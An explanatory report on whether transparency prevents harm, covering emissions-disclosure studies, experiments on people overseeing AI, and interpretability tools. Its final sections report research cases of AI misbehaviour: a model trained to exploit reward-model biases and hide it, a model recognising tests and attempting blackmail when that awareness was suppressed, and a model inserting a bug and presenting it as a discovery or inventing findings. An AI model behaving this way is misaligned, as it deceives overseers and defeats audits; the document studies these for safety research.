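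The evidence doesn't show that all of these emissions moved to other plants. A big coal station might emit 3 million tonnes a year, so a 7% cut would save 210,000 tonnes, which is more than the combined amount that eight plants could emit and remain exempt. Few owners could shift that much to small plants. Company totals may also have fallen by an amount too small or too uneven for researchers to detect. The safest conclusion is that the programme changed how covered plants ran, but nobody has shown that it reduced their owners' total emissions.

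Yang and his co-authors concluded from the early results that mandatory reporting with no threshold could change companies' behaviour on a large scale. Publishing totals for each owner would also help, since moving coal between an owner's plants leaves the total unchanged.

### Factories that could see their rivals' figures

Tomar studied factories and other industrial sites but left out power plants because they already had detailed reporting duties. He had no records for small American sites, so he used large Canadian sites as the comparison. Those sites had been publishing their emissions since 2004, so nothing changed for them in 2012. The two countries also have closely linked economies and energy markets.

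Between 2010 and 2013, American sites cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones once the EPA had published the first figures. Tomar estimated a relative change of −0.082 in the logarithm of site emissions, which converts to e^(−0.082) − 1 = −7.9%. He controlled for lasting differences between sites, fluctuations in each industry, and the price of natural gas, which was changing as fracking spread in the United States.

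Sites could plausibly respond this quickly by making simple improvements. Tomar cites a boiler at an army arsenal in New York State, where new controls and sensors cut carbon dioxide emissions by 4% and took three days to install and test. He also found little sign that companies had moved production abroad, since the cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, whose products are expensive to ship. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 7%, which suggests that the sites weren't simply producing less. However, this estimate was no longer statistically significant when he included all his control variables.

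American companies' capital spending rose by 2.5% of assets relative to that of Canadian firms, which Tomar takes as a sign that they invested in cleaner equipment. This is a surprisingly large response to a government website, and American companies may have been investing more for other reasons. If so, some of the fall in emissions could also have other causes. Canadian sites also make up only a tenth of the sample, and many industries have none.

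Factories reported the figures themselves, as they do for the toxics inventory. The EPA runs electronic checks and can fine a site up to $37,500 a day for falsifying a report, but it had never taken enforcement action under the programme when Tomar wrote. Carbon dioxide from fuel is probably harder to misstate than a toxic leak, because a factory's emissions can be estimated from its fuel bills. Even so, self-reported figures are weaker evidence than the independent measurements that researchers used to check the audits in Gujarat.

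Tomar estimated what sites had emitted in 2008 and 2009, before the programme required records, and found no significant fall when they began measuring their emissions and reporting them privately to the EPA. Emissions fell only after the figures were published. Tomar had to model the earlier emissions and could have missed a small effect, so measurement may have helped a little. But the result counts against the popular idea that companies will manage whatever they measure. In terms of the four links, a true record and a regulator who could read it were apparently not enough to reduce emissions.

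### The British mandate

Since October 2013, UK-incorporated companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to disclose their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies' industrial sites with those of listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their gross margins, the share of sales revenue left after production costs, did not change significantly.

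This study has better data than the American ones. Its figures come from the European Union's emissions trading system, which requires sites to have their emissions verified, not from the annual reports that the new rule affected. A company therefore couldn't create the 8% fall by choosing a flattering method for its annual report. The researchers also added up each company's sites across Europe, so moving emissions between them would not have looked like a cut. Their data didn't cover sites outside Europe, but they cite research that found no evidence of companies moving emissions there.

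The result is puzzling because the public could already look up each site's emissions before 2013. The rule only saved readers from having to find a company's sites and add up the figures. More than two-thirds of the British companies were also giving emissions data to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme. Downar and colleagues suggest that the mandate acted as a "pillory" by displaying a company's total where investors and journalists would see it. But the same law also introduced other environmental and social reporting, and they can't rule out that this contributed.

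Even if these companies really cut their emissions, Europe's total may not have fallen by the same amount. The trading system limits the total by issuing a fixed number of allowances, and a company that emits less can sell its spare allowances to one that emits more. A study of British companies' own emissions can't measure this shift between companies.

The similarity between the three estimates of 7%, 7.9% and 8% is partly a coincidence. The power-plant figure is a change in emissions per unit of electricity, while the other two are changes in tonnes. The rules also differed, as only the British one made companies publish a total that they could not lower by shifting emissions between their own plants.

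### Investors, rivals and lawmakers

Researchers disagree about why publishing emissions would make a company cut them. Yang and his co-authors favour shareholder pressure as the explanation, because listed companies made larger cuts at their plants. That fits Hamilton's evidence on share prices. But listed companies also tend to be bigger and own more plants, so some of their larger cuts may just be emissions moved to other plants.

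Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. When the EPA proposed the programme, it received 766 letters about the largest category of emissions. Most came from manufacturers who objected to the requirements, seven came from environmental advocates, and none came from investors. The greenhouse gas section of an EPA database had over 100,000 page views between January 2013 and June 2020. Tomar considers this frequent use, but it averages fewer than 40 views a day across thousands of sites.

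Tomar thinks the important readers of the emissions data were managers at other factories. A manager at a cement works may know roughly how much cement a local rival sells. If she can also see the rival's emissions, she can work out whether her own plant burns more fuel per tonne. If it does, she knows that burning less is possible. Tomar calls this benchmarking. Differences in emissions within industries shrank by 20–31% after publication, and sites with high emissions for their output tended to make larger cuts.

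Extreme figures often become less extreme on their own, which could produce the same pattern. Tomar therefore repeated the test with more recent figures that the EPA had collected but not yet published. Only the published figures predicted which companies would cut emissions. Companies that looked up their competitors' financial reports more often also made larger cuts. This is good evidence that someone in industry was using the data, though it doesn't explain why companies would spend money to cut emissions that cost them nothing.

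Tomar suggests that the prospect of climate laws motivated the cuts. They were larger in states whose senators supported action on climate change, and at companies that had given money to their local member of the House of Representatives. Neither result is conclusive. States with such senators also have more customers and employees who care about the climate, and a company may cut emissions to make a friendly politician look good. A national carbon price had also become much less likely by the time the EPA published any emissions data.

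These explanations can be compatible. A manager who worries about a future law has a reason to cut emissions, and she can see from her rivals' figures how much is possible. The channels may also differ between industries. Competitors could already get data on power plants before 2010, so the programme mostly made that data more prominent, which matters more to shareholders and journalists than to competitors. Factories had mostly published nothing before, so their data gave competitors useful new information.

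Which explanation is right matters because a motive can disappear even if the data are still published. In September 2026 the EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA fact sheet, 2026). If fear of federal law was the main motive, publishing the same figures today would probably achieve less than it did in 2012.

### A programme in limbo

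In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end most of the reporting programme as well. Its *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) would permanently end reporting for sites in 46 categories after their 2024 figures. Most oil and gas operations would stop reporting until 2034, when a methane charge that Congress has postponed is due to begin.

The EPA estimates that about 8,200 sites and suppliers spend $303 million a year on reporting, of which oil and gas companies spend $256 million. The other industries, which would be permanently exempt from reporting, spend less than a sixth of the total.

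The agency mainly argues that it lacks the legal power to collect most of these data. The Clean Air Act lets it demand information for certain purposes, such as writing standards or finding violations, and it says it has used most of the data for neither. If it needs figures from an industry, it can send that industry a specific request. It accepts that states use the data for their own inventories and that the tax authorities refer to them in rules on credits for storing carbon dioxide, but argues that such uses don't give it that power.

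Carrie Jenks and Sara Dewey, at Harvard, object that the agency dismisses these other uses too easily. They warn in *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2025) that if courts accept the agency's legal argument, it will have less power to collect greenhouse gas data in future. A court could also find that publication reduces pollution and still decide that Congress never authorised it.

The EPA (2025) went further in its press release, claiming that the programme has "no material impact on improving human health and the environment". Tomar's results suggest otherwise, while the later power-plant paper gives the claim some support. By a rough calculation, if each tonne of carbon dioxide does only $10 of damage, preventing about 30 million tonnes a year would cover the cost of reporting. That is about 1% of what the covered sites emitted in 2010. The calculation leaves out what companies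 spend on cutting emissions, and emissions shifted elsewhere would not count as prevented.

Specific requests from the regulator would be a poor replacement if Tomar is right that private reporting changes little. In CBS News' *Trump administration plans to end EPA's greenhouse gas tracking program*, Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, said that ending the programme "blinds Americans to the facts about climate pollution".

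Some of the companies that bear the cost also want to keep all or part of the programme. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) describes how they told the EPA that it helps them comply with foreign governments' rules and show that their products have low emissions. Two senators, the Republican Kevin Cramer and the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse, asked the agency to withdraw the proposal because they feared it would hurt US energy exports and investment in carbon capture. A company with low emissions benefits from a trusted public record because it would find it harder to persuade a buyer with figures that only it had seen.

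By late October 2026 the EPA had not finalized the repeal, and its administrator, Lee Zeldin, had reportedly not decided on its scope. Instead, the agency has postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions. It first moved the deadline from 31 March to 30 October 2026, a delay the National Association of Manufacturers had requested. On 8 October it moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027 (EPA, *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027*, 2026).

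The agency said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and that its reporting software wasn't ready, according to the National Law Review (2026). It skipped the usual public consultation on the second delay. On 22 October two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project, challenged that delay in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Reports on 2026 emissions are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after the new deadline for reports on 2025 emissions.

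Some states are adding their own reporting rules, and two of these would make shifting emissions harder. California's first corporate reports were due on 10 November 2026 and cover whole companies instead of single sites. Washington State is lowering its threshold for electricity companies from 10,000 tonnes to anything above zero, starting with 2027 emissions. Neither state can stop a company from moving its dirtiest production somewhere with weaker rules, but California's company-wide totals should still include that production.

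Ending the federal programme would in principle create another natural experiment, in which researchers could test whether emissions rise again once publication stops. They could probably do this for power plants, because other federal rules require many of them to monitor their emissions. For most factories, they would need the reports that the EPA has proposed to stop collecting.

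## Experiments on people who oversee machines

Inspectability prevents harm only if an overseer can look at how an AI system works and notice that its next answer is wrong. This is much harder than comparing two factories' emissions, which a reader can do at a glance. Researchers have tested how well people do it by randomly assigning them to groups that use the same machine, with the same errors, but see different amounts of how it works.

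### Pricing flats with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the sale prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a simple statistical model. The model added up fixed amounts for a flat's features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

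The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only the prices it produced. The model used either two or eight features, and a separate group had no model.

To test how well participants understood the model, the researchers asked them to guess its predicted price, m, before they saw it. The error was |m − g|, where g was the guess. The researchers measured reliance as |m − p|, where p was the participant's own final estimate of the sale price. Participants did best to stay close to the model's prediction on ordinary flats, where the model was more accurate than they were, and to move away from it when the model priced a flat badly.

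People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the prices from the eight-feature version. The researchers then showed participants an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gave full value to every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

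A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. The evidence from a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms was less consistent. People who saw the formula estimated the flat's price less accurately, but their estimates weren't significantly closer to the model's.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula overloaded people. Someone studying its numbers has less attention left for the flat and may not notice that three bathrooms is odd. The operators at Three Mile Island faced a far worse version of this problem, with more than 100 alarms going off.

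Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have already considered, may also have contributed. Participants who saw the formula correctly guessed that the model would set a high price, and then had that guess in front of them when they made their own estimate. But in a fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers removed the guessing step, and participants who saw the formula still did worse. The difference disappeared when a message warned participants that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms, which fits the overload explanation.

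The formula did help the researchers. They could see that the model overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design a flat it would misprice. They had time to study the model before anyone relied on it, whereas participants had to price one flat after another. Seeing a system's workings may therefore be more useful to an auditor than to an operator making a decision.

### Explanations that raise agreement

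Many AI systems offer a reason for each answer instead of showing how the whole model works. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested such explanations on 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument.

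Earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help used AI systems that were much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their score. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate.

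On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommendation reached 88%. The explanations hardly changed the average because they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They had the same two effects on the law school questions.

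The book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved accuracy on them when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that these people learned to rely on the AI less.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is roughly

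g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. Combinations of the two outperformed either alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If they are right, human oversight will get harder as AI systems overtake the people who check them.

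### Checking language models

Most of the systems in those studies sorted things into categories or predicted numbers. A large language model can also write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how such arguments affect people's judgement. In August 2024 they gave each of 308 American adults eight yes-or-no style questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Each question came with a language model's answer, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

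The two middle columns below give their results. The last two are calculations from those results, for an AI that is right half the time and one that is right 90% of the time.

| What people saw | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy, AI right 50% | Overall accuracy, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
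| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources alone were better at helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, although participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Many wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer because it conflicted with a source. Readers can check an answer against a source, whereas an explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

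The calculations show why studies of explanations can seem to disagree. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people who see explanations score higher on average than people who see only sources. But they catch only 17% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 32% for people who see only sources. An overseer whose job is to prevent rare disasters needs to catch the errors, though the average may matter more in a quiz. The calculations assume that people would agree with a more reliable AI at the same rates, but they would probably trust it more.

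This may also explain a newer result that appears to favour explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with an AI than alone (g = 0.53), but where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the two together did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained itself. But they would also gain by simply agreeing more often with an AI that knows more than they do. The studies with explanations may have differed in other ways too, and AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers.

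Some language models also show a chain of thought, the intermediate text a reasoning model writes before it gives its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this text helps people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. They recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The test had five versions, with 25 people in each.

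| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a chain of thought accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. They were right 60.4% of the time overall, the same as people who saw arguments for and against. These figures don't strongly support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people without informing them. That description better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

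Even these differences are uncertain because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

How convincing people found a chain of thought was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they rated it helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. A muddled chain of thought may therefore be a useful warning. Kim and colleagues similarly found that people rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself.

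Readers notice some flaws in an AI's reasoning much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each of an AI's moral judgement about a picture and a short text, along with its reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in most of the examples. 69% of people reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself, and 66% when it included an invented detail, but only 39% when it left out an important step. The 39% overstates how many people noticed the omission, since 16% reported an error when there was none.

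A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to find an omission, they have to work out what the argument should have included. This is a serious weakness because Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning they had not altered. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording cut the odds that someone would report an error by about 40%, without changing how much people said they trusted the AI. Everyone in the experiment saw some reasoning, so the results don't show whether people would have judged better without any. A reader who checks every step also can't tell whether the text truthfully describes how the model reached its answer.

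### Designs that did better

One remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to price all the flats before learning about the model. People who then saw the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't. This is only indirect evidence for the remedy, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people within the same experiment to price the flats first or later.

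Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses designs by customer ratings might well remove the most effective safeguard.

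*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) compared people's mouse and keyboard activity with how much planted misinformation ended up in their work. Those who relied less on the model tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after checking its answer, apparently without being told to. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the study had 77 participants, and those who used the most false information often copied whole paragraphs. These findings are only correlations, and careful people may be more likely both to read instructions and to check facts.

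Designers can also make the reasoning easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. With ordinary text, people detected 73.5% of errors and took about 65 seconds per problem. With an interactive diagram that linked each number to the calculation that produced it, they detected 85.6% and took about 58 seconds. Both formats contained the same reasoning, so the improvement came from the presentation.

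The maths problems suited this approach because anyone who looked at the right step could check it. Errors were also very common, as 450 of the 500 solutions the researchers drew from were flawed. People who find an error in almost everything they check have good reason to stay alert. The diagram might not help as much if only one solution in a thousand were wrong.

There is weaker evidence that it helps to show people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. In a small study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both accepted wrong answers least often. But Bansal and colleagues, who tested about 100 people per group, found that highlighting evidence for the two most likely answers instead of just one did not significantly improve accuracy.

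### When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from someone who had examined it closely. They earned more if their estimates were accurate. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed high.

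Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimator didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 when the estimator did. Estimators trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned, or may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimator to discount what they said.

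Later experiments gave mixed results. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters did not find it in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013). In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose a conflict, most turned it down and gave better advice.

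The difference may depend on whether the adviser can avoid the conflict of interest. A factory that has to publish its emissions can reduce them, and Sah and Loewenstein's advisers could refuse the incentive. The advisers in the original experiment could not avoid their conflict, and neither could Gujarat's pollution auditors while plants chose and paid them. The reform there removed the conflict instead of disclosing it, so the auditors had nothing to compensate for.

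### From online tasks to trained operators

Most of these experiments used members of the public who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. An air traffic controller or a radiologist has years of training and much more to lose from a mistake. Training might well prevent some of the failures. For example, an experienced estate agent would probably notice that a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms is odd, even while looking at a formula.

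Some evidence suggests that the choice of participants matters. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, gained less from working with AI than other participants. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts in fields such as medicine.

Even experienced people can rely too much on machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. The study didn't test explanations, so it doesn't show whether seeing how a machine reached its suggestion would reduce this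 over-reliance or increase it.

Short online tasks are most useful for showing that a plausible design can fail and for comparing many designs cheaply. They are poor predictors of how many errors a trained operator would miss. They also can't reproduce the effect of watching a machine perform correctly for months, which may make an expert less watchful than a newcomer.

Employers can plant errors in real work to measure directly how well the people overseeing machines notice them. At many airports, software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security staff notice.

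## Tests of reading an AI model's internal workings

An AI model's explanation of its answer may not describe how the model reached it, so researchers have tried to examine the computation itself. Some build models simple enough for a person to read. Others try to find out what the parts of an ordinary trained model do.

### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. She pointed out that any explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a secret tool used in US courts to predict reoffending, may draw on more than 100 facts about each person. Rudin cited a rule a few lines long that was about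 as accurate using only age, sex and past offences.

Her argument works best for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as a criminal record, but nobody has found a rule a few lines long that can write computer programs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested how close a language model can come to being as easy to understand as such a rule.

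In an ordinary language model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit affects many others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, gradually increasing the share of zeros. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, which left each unit with few connections to trace.

The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of units that could do it while every other unit was frozen at its average activity. These sets, or circuits, were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers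 froze only the circuit and left the rest of the model running, the model did much worse at the task, which showed that it relied on the circuit.

The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. Near the start of the model, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the place where the quotation should close.

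A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The prediction was correct, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a neat diagram would be, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have led to a wrong prediction.

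Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers took about a day to work out each of three circuits by hand, and they had picked ones that looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. But Rudin's claim that models can be made readable with little loss of accuracy does not hold for language models built this way.

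### Splitting a model's activity into features

Anyone inspecting a commercial AI model has to work with a system that was not designed to be readable. As the model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely represents one concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units by letting their representations overlap.

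A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network designed to undo this overlap. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it as learning a dictionary with more entries than the layer has numbers, where each entry is meant to have one meaning. These entries are called features.

Researchers first run a lot of text through the model and record the activations x at one layer. The autoencoder converts each x into a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features:

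x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations. In the classic version, training adjusts the directions and the rule for choosing strengths so as to minimise

(size of x − x̂)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a total strength of 7. They also equal 5 times the third direction, for a total strength of 5. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours the description with one concept instead of two. That description is a guess about how the model itself works.

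A person or another AI model names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The name can be wrong, since a feature that responds to passages about a bridge might represent tourism. To check the name, researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model runs, and see whether the output changes as they would expect if the name were right. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A test like this shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but not that it is the only place where the model represents the concept.

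### A search for a planted objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a test of whether auditors could use these methods to find something harmful. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores their answers. The team taught a language model that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so.

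*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes four human teams that investigated a model without knowing its objective or how researchers had trained the model to pursue it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies.

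The successful teams used sparse autoencoders among other methods. They also searched the training data, and anyone who found documents there about the biases of reward models would have little need to look inside the model. The experiment is a good reason to give auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability. With only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the results.

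### Words the model has not yet written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read activations that takes less computation. It converts the activations at a middle layer into a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

A small change in a middle layer's activations, h, also changes the activations at the final layer. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in the first affects each number in the second. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 passages to remove effects peculiar to any one of them. Leaving out some rescaling, the lens is

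word scores = U × J × h

where J is the averaged table and U is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each token. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and treats the middle layer as if it were already the last one.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby and left the other activations unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, similar swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

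The lens is most useful for safety when a model detects a test and changes its behaviour, as Volkswagen's engine software did. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words and word fragments, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

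The ordinary test had therefore made the model look a little safer than it was. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Removing so many directions may also have changed its behaviour in other ways, so 7% is at best a rough estimate of how often it would attempt blackmail if it believed the emails.

Anthropic has also used such methods on the models it sells. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company looked for hidden goals and other faults in Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to transcripts from the audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it decided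 to add the bug, before the model had written any word about deception. A careful reader could have caught this from the transcript alone, but a developer can't read millions of transcripts carefully, and the lens might help it decide where to look.

The lens also helped to explain an incident described in Claude Opus 4.5's system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. An auditing agent gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer and made up more positive findings. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had treated the search results as an attack. This makes the omission seem less sinister, but it doesn't excuse the invented findings.

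Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model from the 2025 audit. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared when they used the lens on a version without the planted objective, or when they used the logit lens on the model that had it. This is impressive, but the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have seen them in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and might well have overlooked them.

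The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that harmful behaviour a model has learned thoroughly might bypass the part of the model that the lens can read. A reading that shows no sign of harm is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Tools that barely beat random ones

Convincing pictures of a model's workings have misled researchers before. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, which should have changed the maps completely. Some methods passed this test, but with some popular ones the maps hardly changed, so those maps couldn't have been showing what the model had learned.

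Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed either the features' directions or their activity patterns at random, and compared the resulting autoencoders with fully trained ones.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How easily the features can be interpreted | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few features detect a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
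| How well editing features changes the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A high score on these measures is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. The trained features may still be meaningful, because the partly random versions also learned something from the model. The last row is the most worrying, since changing a feature was supposed to be the stricter test.

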